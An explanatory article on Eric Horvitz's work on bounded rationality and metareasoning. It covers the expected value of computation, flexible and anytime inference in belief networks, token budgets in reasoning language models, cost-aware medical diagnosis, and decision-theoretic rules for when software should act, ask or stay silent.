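# Eric Horvitz's research on bounded rationality, metareasoning and decision-theoretic AI

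## What does it mean to act rationally without enough time to compute?

Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist and Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer. In the 1980s, at Stanford University, he began to study bounded rationality, which is rational choice by a reasoner with limited time, memory or information. His central idea was to treat computation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks, and to use decision theory to choose how much of it to do, as a doctor might use the theory to choose between treatments. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Horvitz later applied the same calculation to programs that work alongside people and must choose whether to act, ask or stay silent.

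### Expected utility and belief networks

Decision theory combines the axioms of probability with axioms about preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who obeys these axioms acts as though they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

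Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* uses an example from intensive care. A program must advise whether to give a patient a costly or dangerous treatment for a condition the patient may not have. There are four possible outcomes. Horvitz drew curves for this case but gave no figures, so the utilities below are invented, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

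| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do not treat | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability of the condition given the symptoms, then

EU(treat) = 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p)

EU(do not treat) = 0.1p + 1.0(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, treatment scores 0.66 and no treatment scores 0.73, so the doctor should not treat. At p = 0.5, the scores are 0.70 and 0.55, so the doctor should treat. The scores are equal at p = 4/11, or about 0.36, so the doctor only needs to know whether p is above or below that value.

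The hard part is finding p. A common tool is the belief network, a graph of uncertain propositions whose arrows show which probabilities depend directly on which others. In a network for intensive care, an arrow might run from "kinked breathing tube" to "airway pressure". A missing arrow means that one proposition has no direct bearing on another. Leaving out arrows saves a great deal of storage, since a complete table of probabilities for 37 yes-or-no propositions would need 2³⁷ entries, about 137 billion.

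A program can pass new evidence along the arrows of a network in time proportional to the network's size if no more than one path joins any two nodes. Medical networks often contain loops, and simple message passing does not work correctly on them. For example, if a disease causes two symptoms and both symptoms affect a third measurement, the same evidence reaches the measurement by two routes and is counted twice.

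Gregory Cooper, a colleague of Horvitz's at Stanford, proved that inference in belief networks is in general NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A logical formula can be written as a network, with a node for each variable and a final node that is true only when the whole formula is true. The final node has a probability above zero exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies the formula, so a fast general method for inference would also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied. The known exact methods take time exponential in the size of the problem in the worst case. Inference is fast in many particular networks, but a designer cannot count on getting one of them.

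### Satisficing and Type II rationality

The economist Herbert Simon had raised the general problem in 1955. He observed that decision theory defines rational action for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which real decision makers lack. He proposed satisficing instead, which means accepting an option that is good enough rather than continuing to search for the best.

Many researchers in artificial intelligence sided with Simon. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes how this happened in medicine. Early probabilistic programs for heart disease and abdominal pain did about as well as experts, but only in narrow areas and only by assuming that a patient had a single disease and that the symptoms were independent given that disease. When researchers wanted broader systems in the 1970s, many gave up on probability as unworkable and devised their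 own scoring schemes, such as the "certainty factors" of the diagnostic program Mycin. Later analyses, some of them by Horvitz and David Heckerman, found that several of these schemes imposed independence assumptions that were at least as strict as the old ones and harder to see.

The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a different remedy in 1952. He distinguished Type I rationality, which follows decision theory but ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from Type II rationality, which takes them into account.

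In the 1987 paper, Horvitz placed his work "in the spirit of Good". He objected that satisficing may settle for an answer far worse than a more careful analysis could reach, and that the loss may be especially large in high-stakes decisions. Good's approach has another advantage, which is that a Type II reasoner has a principled reason to stop when more thought would not be worth the effort. Simon's satisficer needs a standard of "good enough", but his proposal does not by itself fix one.

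Horvitz still accepts rules of thumb. When delay is harmful, a crude method can have a higher expected utility than an exact analysis, and a consistent decision theorist should then prefer it. Scarce resources, he wrote, can turn "the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". He disagrees with the satisficing tradition about how to choose the shortcut and whether that choice can follow from a theory. In 1987 he had arguments for his view but no measured comparison. He also conceded that decision theory offers no guidance on the earlier step of framing the problem, which involves deciding which propositions to include and in how much detail.

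The work belonged to a project called Protos, short for "project on computational resources and tradeoffs". Horvitz's 1990 Stanford dissertation describes a program, also called Protos, that computes probabilities for urgent medical decisions and determines when to stop computing and recommend an action.

### Comprehensive value

To bring the reasoner's own costs into the theory, Horvitz split the value of a computation in two. The object-related value is the expected utility of the best action or result available at a given moment, leaving aside what it took to get there. The inference-related cost is the loss that comes from the computing itself. Delay is the obvious case, but memory counts as well, and so does a physician's inability to follow the reasons behind a machine's recommendation. The comprehensive value is what remains after subtracting the cost. In the simplest case, where the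 two parts are independent,

comprehensive value = object-related value − inference-related cost

When they interact, a more complicated function must replace the subtraction. In the intensive-care example, Horvitz instead multiplied the value of an answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as the patient waits.

As the program computes, its estimate of p grows more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath and delay does harm, so the comprehensive value rises to a peak and then declines. The best method depends on how quickly that harm grows, even when the probabilities and treatments stay the same. Suppose one method improves quickly at first and then slows down, while another starts slowly but ends up ahead. Under moderate time pressure, the slow starter reaches the higher peak. If the patient's oxygen falls to a critical level, the quick starter does. If blood pressure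 suddenly collapses, the best choice may be a stored rule that needs almost no computation, even though its advice is cruder than what either method could eventually give.

### Flexible computation

Stopping a computation early helps only if the partial result is worth something. Computer scientists had mostly studied how long an algorithm takes to finish, which implicitly gives a complete answer full value and a partial answer none. Horvitz wanted methods whose partial results steadily gain value with more computing time, and called this flexible computation.

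His simplest example was sorting a file of records, say a library's list of borrowers with overdue books. Let the resource fraction be the time allowed divided by the time a complete sort would need. Horvitz asked for four properties as this fraction goes from zero to one:

- Value continuity: the value of the result and the cost of getting it change without sudden jumps. Stopping the sort slightly early leaves the file slightly less orderly.
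- Value monotonicity: the object-related value rises with the time allowed. Further sorting makes the list more useful, never less.
- Convergence: given enough time, the method reaches the best possible result, here a completely sorted file.
- Value dominance: there are stretches of time over which the comprehensive value, with the cost of waiting included, keeps rising. During such a stretch the librarian gains more from a better list than the wait takes away.

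Digital machines work in discrete steps and cannot achieve perfect continuity, so Horvitz settled for limiting the size of the jumps.

The value of a partly sorted file depends on what the user needs. In *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1988) stressed that partial results have several dimensions of quality, and his dissertation develops this idea using standard sorting algorithms. Selection sort puts records into their final places one at a time, starting from one end of the file, which suits a librarian who needs to see the worst offenders first. Shellsort moves records throughout the file towards roughly the right positions. Heapsort finishes sooner than either on large files, but Horvitz treated its partial results as worthless. He found that the best algorithm for a given deadline could depend on how much the user valued each kind of order.

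Flexibility has a price, since producing usable partial results usually makes the complete job slower. It pays when the deadline is uncertain. Take an all-or-nothing method that finishes at time r, and suppose that a modified version also offers a partial result at an earlier time r′. If the modification costs no time, then

gain in expected utility = P(deadline falls between r′ and r) × (value of the partial result − value of having no result)

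If there is a 30 per cent chance that the deadline arrives before the computation finishes, and a partial result is worth 0.5 more than nothing, the expected gain from a flexible method that can return partial results is 0.15. If there is sure to be enough time, the gain is zero and the faster, inflexible method is better.

Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy developed very similar ideas in their 1988 work on planning under time pressure, and Horvitz acknowledged the similarity in his dissertation. Dean and Boddy's name for such methods, anytime algorithms, is the one that caught on. *Reasoning about computational resource allocation*, an article in the student computing magazine XRDS, defines them as algorithms that "exchange execution time for quality of results".

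### Bounded optimality

Flexible methods widen the choice of what to compute. Horvitz also needed a standard for choosing well, and the 1987 paper introduced one under the name bounded optimality: getting the most utility from computation, given stated assumptions about the problems to expect and the limits on reasoning resources. For a single problem this means picking the strategy S and the amount of resource r with the highest comprehensive value V:

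S* = argmax over S of [ max over r of V(S, r) ]

Stopping at once and acting counts as one of the strategies. To compare whole agents over a longer period, one sums each agent's value across types of problem. For each type, one takes the value of the agent's best default action, adds whatever its best computation contributes, and multiplies the total by how often that type occurs. The sum assumes that problems arrive independently and that their frequency does not depend on the agent.

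A later page on Horvitz's website, *Bounded optimality*, contrasts this goal with the heuristic approaches of Simon and the organisation theorist James March. The standard applies to a system's design across all the challenges it will meet, so a bounded-optimal system can still get individual cases wrong.

Horvitz acknowledged that bounded optimality may not be well defined in every setting. Asking what an agent believes can change what it believes, a problem that he and Heckerman likened to measurement in quantum physics. The best decision about how to reason may also depend on reasoning about that decision, which leads to an infinite regress. Horvitz accepted that in many cases a designer would have to stop the regress at a limit found by trial or simply assumed. Checking that a choice is optimal also takes time, which lowers the value of the answer. Proving bounded optimality would require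 showing that no better method exists within the same limits, and such a proof is rarely available. Horvitz settled for comparing a fixed set of known strategies, with much of the analysis done when the system is designed, which is a workable engineering standard but much weaker than "optimality" suggests.

### Bounded conditioning

*Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) adapts an exact method by Judea Pearl into a flexible one for the original problem, inference in belief networks with loops.

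1. Find a set of nodes that together cut every loop. Once these nodes have fixed values, the rest of the network behaves as if it had no loops.
2. List every combination of values the cut nodes can take. Each combination is a separate case, and a program can solve each case quickly. With n yes-or-no nodes there are 2ⁿ cases, which is where the exponential cost reappears.
3. When evidence arrives, compute the probability of each case given that evidence. This is the weight of the case, and the weights add up to one.
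4. Solve the cases in order, heaviest first.
5. After each one, work out the lowest and highest values the final answer could still have. In an unsolved case the probability of interest must lie between 0 and 1, so

lower bound = sum over solved cases of (weight × probability found in that case)

upper bound = lower bound + total weight of the unsolved cases

The gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the unsolved cases. Suppose four cases have weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the probability of the condition in the heaviest case is 0.8. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the upper bound is 0.90. The threshold in the treatment example was about 0.36, which is below the lower bound, so the doctor can already recommend treatment with three of the four cases unsolved. If the probability in the next case is 0.6, the bounds tighten to 0.58 and 0.78, and the recommendation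 stays the same.

How fast the gap closes depends on how unequal the weights are. If all are equal, each solved case removes the same small slice of the gap. If they are very unequal, the gap can close much faster at first. In the dissertation, Horvitz considered fourteen yes-or-no cut nodes, each taking its likelier value with probability 0.8, which makes 16,384 cases. He put the number of cases needed to halve the gap at 107. Adding up the weights gives about 180, still little more than one per cent of the total.

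The main trial in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) used ALARM, a 37-node network that Ingo Beinlich and colleagues had built for monitoring patients in intensive care. Cutting the network's loops with five nodes produced 144 subproblems. Each took about 12 seconds on a 17-megahertz machine, so a full solution needed roughly 29 minutes. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, or every three subproblems. After 72 seconds it was a quarter of its original width, with about 95 per cent of the subproblems still unsolved.

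The times in seconds depend on the hardware of the period, but the shape of the curve depends on the weights. In ALARM, a few combinations of values carried most of the probability. Horvitz and colleagues saw the same rapid early progress in another run on the network, with 108 subproblems of about 5 seconds each. Both results come from preliminary tests, and the 36-second figure is for updates on a single piece of evidence. When new observations arrived before the program had finished processing the old ones, the weights became uncertain, and the narrowest gap the program could reach grew with each observation.

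A known rate of convergence is also necessary for estimating the expected value of computation, Horvitz's measure of whether more computing is worth the time and other resources it uses.

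## How does a machine decide whether to keep thinking or act?

A program should keep computing as long as some further stretch of computing has a positive expected value of computation (EVC), and otherwise act on the best answer it has. Horvitz and colleagues derived the EVC calculation in 1989 and applied it to a case from intensive care.

### The ventilator case

A 75-year-old woman in an intensive-care unit suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and her doctors must decide whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. A patient with severe lung disease can take a long time to come off a ventilator, so using one needlessly could mean a long stay in hospital and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and the doctors wait, she may go into cardiac arrest.

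A program advises doctors by computing the probability of respiratory failure from a belief network. Let φ be the probability it would report if it had time to finish. Until the computation finishes, φ is unknown, but the program can assign probabilities to its possible values. If the doctors have to act at once, only the mean of this distribution matters, because the expected utility of each action is a linear function of φ.

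More computing narrows the distribution and may move its mean. Nobody can know the new mean in advance, but earlier runs on the same network show how quickly the distribution tends to narrow, which helps in estimating how likely each new mean is. For a further computing time t,

EVC(t) = expected utility of the best decision after computing for t, averaged over the possible new means

− expected utility of the best decision now

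− cost of delay for t

The gain comes only from cases where the new mean changes the decision. If every possible new mean favours the ventilator, more computing adds nothing, however uncertain φ remains.

Horvitz and colleagues also defined the expected value of perfect computation, which is what it would be worth to learn φ instantly and at no cost:

EVPC = expected utility of the best decision once φ is known, averaged over the possible values of φ − expected utility of the best decision now

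The EVPC is an upper limit on what any amount of computing about φ can gain. If even a short run would lose more through delay than the EVPC, the program can stop without further analysis.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, are as follows.

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 80 | 60 |
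| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability of failure, the expected utility is 60 + 20p with the ventilator and 100 − 100p without it. The two are equal at p = 1/3. Suppose the program has so far established that φ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely. At the mean of 0.4, the expected utility is 68 with the ventilator and 60 without it, so if the doctors act now, they should use the ventilator.

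Perfect computation would change that decision if φ turned out to be below 1/3, which has a probability of one in three. In those cases withholding the ventilator is better by 8 points on average, so the EVPC is 8/3, or 2.67.

Now suppose that the gap between the bounds on φ halves every 36 seconds, as it did in a typical run on the ALARM network, and that the new mean is equally likely to fall anywhere the narrower bounds allow. After 36 seconds the bounds are 0.2 apart, so the mean must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. There is a one-in-six chance that it is below 1/3, where withholding is better by an average of 2 points, so the expected gain from the extra computation is 0.33 points. Suppose also that each second of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.012 points.

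| Further computing | Possible new means | Expected gain | Cost of delay | EVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.432 | −0.099 |
| 72 seconds | 0.25 to 0.55 | 1.389 | 0.864 | 0.525 |
| 108 seconds | 0.225 to 0.575 | 2.012 | 1.296 | 0.716 |
| 144 seconds | 0.2125 to 0.5875 | 2.336 | 1.728 | 0.608 |

A program that looks only 36 seconds ahead will stop at once, although computing for 72 seconds would be worthwhile and 108 seconds would be better still. The rule in the 1989 paper avoids this mistake because it lets the program stop only when the EVC is zero or negative for all values of t, but checking many values takes longer than checking one. In *Principles and applications of continual computation*, Horvitz (2001) states that looking one step ahead is enough if each further second improves the result by less than the one before and the loss per second stays constant.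 The example doesn't meet this condition, because the first 36 seconds add only 0.33 to the expected gain and the second 36 add 1.06.

The EVC also depends on where the bounds move, not only on how fast they narrow. Horvitz and colleagues likewise assumed that φ and the future mean were each evenly distributed, but these assumptions are not quite consistent, because together they make values near the middle of the range more likely than values at the ends. If the first 36 seconds instead revealed which half of the range contained φ, the expected gain would be 2.0 and computing would be worthwhile immediately.

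Subtracting a fixed amount of value for each second of delay is another simplification. In the 1989 model, delay reduces the benefit of treating a patient who is in respiratory failure, until treatment is worth no more than doing nothing. This also raises the threshold for treatment. If delay cut the value of ventilating such a patient from 80 to 40, the doctors would need the probability of respiratory failure to be above 1/2, instead of 1/3, to justify the ventilator.

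When Horvitz and colleagues tested the expected value of computation (EVC) on their intensive-care network, they found that the probability estimate could cross the decision threshold well before the program had computed the final probability. Their bounding method could also deliver a large fraction of the expected value of perfect computation (EVPC) long before it finished. They called these results preliminary and did not compare the EVC with a simpler stopping rule, such as always computing for one minute.

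### The cost of metareasoning

Calculating the EVC also takes time, while the patient waits. Accounting for that time leads back to the infinite regress that Horvitz had acknowledged. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian added the practical objection that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Horvitz and his colleagues had already conceded that the overhead could be significant.

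One reply is to include the overhead in the calculation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how a program should divide its time between planning a solution and carrying it out. They called this the metareasoning-partition problem and wrote the total time as

total time = execution time + metareasoning time + a constant for working out the split

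The constant is where the regress stops. It can be small because, for some simple models of how results improve, the best split follows from a formula. Suppose first that the program does no planning and only has to choose when to stop. If the value of a result after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt) and delay costs c per second, the best time to stop is

t* = ln(k/c) / k

At this point, another moment of computing would add exactly as much value as the delay takes away. With k = 0.1 and a penalty for delay of c = 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, and the comprehensive value is 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the value to 0.02. Horvitz and Breese allowed 0.01 seconds for this calculation.

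In the model, planning raises k, the rate at which the result improves. Suppose each second of planning adds 0.05 to k, an invented rate, and each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from the result's value. The best division is about 4.5 seconds of planning and 6.5 seconds of execution, which raises the comprehensive value from 0.23 without planning to 0.44. If each second of planning adds only 0.005 to k, the program should not plan at all. Metareasoning can thus take a large share of the total time and still be worthwhile, but someone has to measure these rates beforehand. In 1990 Horvitz and Breese were still collecting such measurements for belief networks.

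Designers can also do the metareasoning before the system is used. Horvitz and colleagues proposed simulating plausible patterns of evidence, recording how quickly the bounds converged for each, and storing the results for use in an emergency. Horvitz's online list of papers, *Bounded Rationality & Metareasoning*, groups related work on compiling decisions under the heading "From reasoning to reflex". A stored policy is fast but may work poorly in situations the designers did not foresee.

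The 2001 paper extends this approach to the time a computer spends idle between tasks, which Horvitz called continual computation. Suppose a program expects either problem A, with probability 0.6, or problem B, with probability 0.4. A takes ten seconds to solve and B takes four, so the expected wait is 7.6 seconds. If the program spends five idle seconds on A, the expected wait falls to 4.6 seconds. If it instead solves B and spends the remaining second on A, the expected wait falls only to 5.4 seconds. Each idle second spent on a problem saves one second of waiting if that problem arrives, so the program should solve the most likely problem first, however long it takes, and then move to the next most likely.

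When delay does more harm for some problems than for others, the program should rank them by probability multiplied by the harm per second of delay. An emergency with a probability of 0.05 and a harm of 20 per second then comes before a routine request with a probability of 0.6 and a harm of 1 per second. These rules need little metareasoning because a rough ranking is enough, but they hold only in special cases. Horvitz acknowledged that the general problem of dividing idle time is intractable, and the program still needs some idea of what it will face next.

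Russell and Subramanian proposed a more radical solution. They took up the term bounded optimality, which they credited to Horvitz's 1987 paper, and applied it to whole programs instead of to individual acts of reasoning. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax over programs l that M can run of V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected value of what happens when M runs l. The score already includes the effects of slow reasoning, because a chess program that thinks too long loses on time. The program does not have to justify each of its computations, or contain any explicit metareasoning. It only has to do at least as well overall as every other program the machine could run.

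They proved results for a simple class of programs, using a mail-sorting machine as an example. The machine has several procedures for reading an address, each with a running time and an expected quality, and it must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. If the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence may be better. In their example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. Running them in order and using the best result available at the deadline has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for running the slowest one alone.

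Under this definition, the running program avoids the regress, but the designer has to search for l*. Russell and Subramanian could do this for their mail sorter but not for chess on an ordinary computer. The regress objection therefore defeats a program that tries to optimise every level of its own reasoning as it runs. It is much weaker against a control rule that takes little computation and has been tested by designers on the kinds of problem the program will meet.

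### Thinking budgets in language models

Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or fragment of a word) takes computing time. A developer can limit the number of tokens, but a fixed limit doesn't adjust to how hard a question turns out to be. A rule based on the expected value of computation (EVC) would continue the reasoning only while the expected improvement in the answer outweighed the extra computing time.

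De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward based on this idea. They took it from Russell and Eric Wefald's "value of computation", a close relative of the EVC. For each chain of reasoning,

reward = log P(correct answer given the question and the reasoning) − log P(correct answer given the question alone) − γ × number of tokens

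where γ sets the price of a token. The model generated four chains for each question. The researchers discarded those that scored below the average for that question and trained the model on the rest, going through this cycle five times. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction.

They compared the method with STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that leads to correct answers, whatever its length. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the reward that penalizes length cut the average output from 223 tokens to 171, while accuracy went from 47.4 to 50.1 per cent. On an 8-billion-parameter model, output fell from 215 tokens to 146 and accuracy went from 61.9 to 63.5 per cent. The accuracy differences are within the margins of error, so the clear gain is shorter output.

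De Sabbata and colleagues also tested whether the models reasoned less on easy questions than on hard ones. They classed a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning, and as hard otherwise. With the reward that penalised tokens, the smaller model used 50 per cent fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 per cent fewer under STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36.0 per cent with the penalty and 35.9 per cent under STaR. The penalty made the larger model more concise but no better at matching effort to difficulty.

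Training builds the trade-off into each model in advance, so neither calculates an EVC when it answers a question. This makes the method closer to a precomputed policy than to the ventilator program. The penalty for each token is also constant, whereas the harm from delay in intensive care depends on the patient.

Models may adapt their reasoning even when nobody penalises them for reasoning longer. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles. Each puzzle listed 3 to 16 variables and the results of several trials, and the model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome under a given logical rule. A solver can test the pairs one by one, which requires little memory, or use each trial to eliminate pairs, which requires tracking all that remain. Another language model classified the strategy in each response and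 agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of a test set.

The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. The shift was weaker for rules under which a single trial eliminates few pairs, and the Qwen models hardly shifted there. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource-rational behaviour emerges from longer reasoning without any explicit reward for saving effort. Their evidence shows that the choice of method varies sensibly with the problem, but their best statistical model, which used the number of possible pairs and the number of trials, accounted for only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). The experiment did not test whether the models stopped at the right time.

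Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, studied persistence more directly, using existing records of people and six open-weight reasoning models working on the same problems. The main comparison used 400 visual puzzles. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.30 for the five models with enough data. But when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were about 21 per cent shorter than their failed ones.

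A long attempt that fails may still have been rational, since the value of continuing depends on what the reasoner could expect at the time. People also sometimes worked hard and failed. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle and cannot identify any one model's stopping rule. When Wang analysed people and models separately on a third set of problems, about relations between objects, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups.

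To help settle the matter, Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and measuring how accuracy changes. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long attempts may be worthwhile on average even though many fail. If it levels off while the reasoning gets longer, the extra tokens are wasted. The experiment would produce a convergence curve like the one Horvitz and colleagues measured for their belief network. An EVC calculation for a language model would need such a curve.

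### When tests cost more than computing

For some tasks, computing is so cheap that there is little point in rationing it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that Horvitz co-authored, puts the cost of running the model at about $0.15 per case, compared with thousands of dollars for medical tests. The relevant quantity is then the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding. A doctor should compare this gain with the cost of learning it, just as the ventilator program compares the gain from computing with the harm from delay.

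The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. Each visit costs $300 and can include several questions. Test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 list.

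Nori and colleagues compared MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors, with OpenAI's o3 model working alone. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. The fourth challenges the leading diagnosis, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

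| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 pursued a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first, confirmed the answer with a targeted test and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The researchers concluded that the model on its own "seemed to lack a theory of information value", because it ordered tests that were reasonable given its current hypotheses rather than those that would reduce uncertainty most per dollar.

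MAI-DxO approximates that theory through instructions in ordinary language. The panel commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold, without calculating the expected utility of each possible test. Unless the designers derive that threshold from the costs of error and further testing, the stopping rule is closer to Simon's satisficing than to the EVC. Still, the results show that instructing a model to consider prices and probabilities can improve its choices considerably, even without an exact calculation.

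Twenty-one general doctors attempted 56 of the cases and averaged 20 per cent accuracy at $2,963 per case, but they could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The benchmark included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in a healthy person. The prices also leave out the risk of a procedure and the delay before a result arrives. Delay was the main drawback in the ventilator case.

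## When should a computer act for a person, ask or stay silent?

At Microsoft Research in the 1990s, Horvitz applied the reasoning behind the ventilator program to software that helps people with everyday computer work. For this software, the main unknown is what the person wants, and the scarce resource is their attention. His online reading list, *Bounded Rationality & Metareasoning*, places this work under the "human dimension" of bounded rationality.

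### Lumière and the Office Assistant

The Lumière project began in 1993 as an attempt to infer what software users were trying to do and when they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people worked on tasks in Excel while an "experimental help system" gave them advice on a second screen. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who could see the user's screen but did not know the tasks.

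The experts could often work out what a user wanted, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did harm. Users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began their suggestions with "if you are trying to...".

The Excel prototype used a belief network covering about 40 kinds of problem. Its evidence included user actions such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity and undoing a recent action. The program estimated what help the user needed and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. When that probability passed a threshold, the program offered advice in a small window, which closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it. Users could adjust the threshold with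 a "volume control" for interruptions.

Microsoft released the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was an animated paperclip, with Office 97. It covered many goals, up to thousands in each application, but its models were shallower than Lumière's. It kept no lasting profile of the user's skills, considered only a few recent actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question.

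Microsoft also left out Lumière's method for deciding when to interrupt. The probabilistic part of the Office Assistant worked only when a user asked for help. On his web page *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz writes that the Office team used fairly simple rules to bring up the character with tips, and that the researchers had worried this would distract people. The Assistant's interruptions are therefore poor evidence against Horvitz's approach. But this account comes from a researcher whose design the product team did not fully adopt, and neither the paper nor the web page reports a trial comparing Lumière's interruptions with the rule-based ones.

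### LookOut and the three choices

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) set out a general rule for deciding when a computer should act, ask or do nothing. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the computer may take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. The researchers had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. After estimating this probability, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

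Each choice has one utility if the user has the goal and another if not. The figures below are illustrative.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 100 | 0 |
| Ask | 80 | 70 |
| Stay silent | 40 | 100 |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, then

EU(act) = 100p

EU(ask) = 80p + 70(1 − p)

EU(stay silent) = 40p + 100(1 − p)

Staying silent and asking are equally good at p = 3/7, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good at p = 7/9, or about 0.78. LookOut should therefore stay silent below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above 0.78.

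Asking is best in the middle range because the user's answer provides information. If the answer settles the matter, the program can then do the right thing, which is worth 100 in either case. Asking takes away 20 points if the user wants to schedule and 30 if not. At p = 0.6, the best choice without asking is silence, worth 64, so the answer is worth 36 points. Asking takes away 24 on average, which leaves a net gain of 12. This gain is the value of information minus the loss from asking. The expected value of computation (EVC) involves the same comparison, with further computing in place of the user's answer.

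The thresholds depend on the value assigned to each outcome. Suppose LookOut also sent the other person an acceptance, so that acting wrongly was worth −100 instead of 0. The threshold for acting would rise from 0.78 to 0.89, while the threshold for asking would stay at 0.43, so the program would ask in more cases. Now suppose acting wrongly was worth 0 again, but the user was concentrating hard and asking was worth 15 points less. Asking would never be the best choice, and the program would stay silent below 0.625 and act above it.

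Better design can also make mistakes less harmful. When LookOut could not identify the day, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing. If a less intrusive service raised the value of a mistaken action from 0 to 40, LookOut could act at a probability of 0.6. Horvitz also studied how long users spent on a message before they were ready to schedule. This time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut could delay its offer to match.

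LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz did not report how often LookOut guessed correctly or whether it saved people time, so his paper explains the method but does not show that it worked better than a simpler one.

### The cost of interruption

Email alerts raise a similar problem, except that the user will probably see the message eventually. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, called human attention "the most valuable and scarcest commodity in human-computer interaction". Their rule is to alert the user when waiting would cost more than interrupting:

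net value of an alert = expected wait until the user would look anyway × expected loss per minute − expected cost of interrupting now

A classifier uses a message's text and header to estimate how urgent it is. A belief network estimates what the user is doing from evidence such as the calendar, recent computer activity and sounds in the office.

Suppose a message has a 20 per cent chance of being urgent. It loses 3 points of value per minute of delay if it is urgent and 0.1 if it is not, so the expected loss is 0.68 points per minute. If the user will next check email in 20 minutes, an immediate alert saves 13.6 points. But the alert also interrupts the user, which loses 20 points if the user is writing and 2 if the user is browsing. If the chances of these are 70 and 30 per cent, the expected loss from interrupting is 14.6 points. This is more than the alert would save, so the computer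 should wait. If the user were not going to check for 30 minutes, the alert would save 20.4 points and be worth sending.

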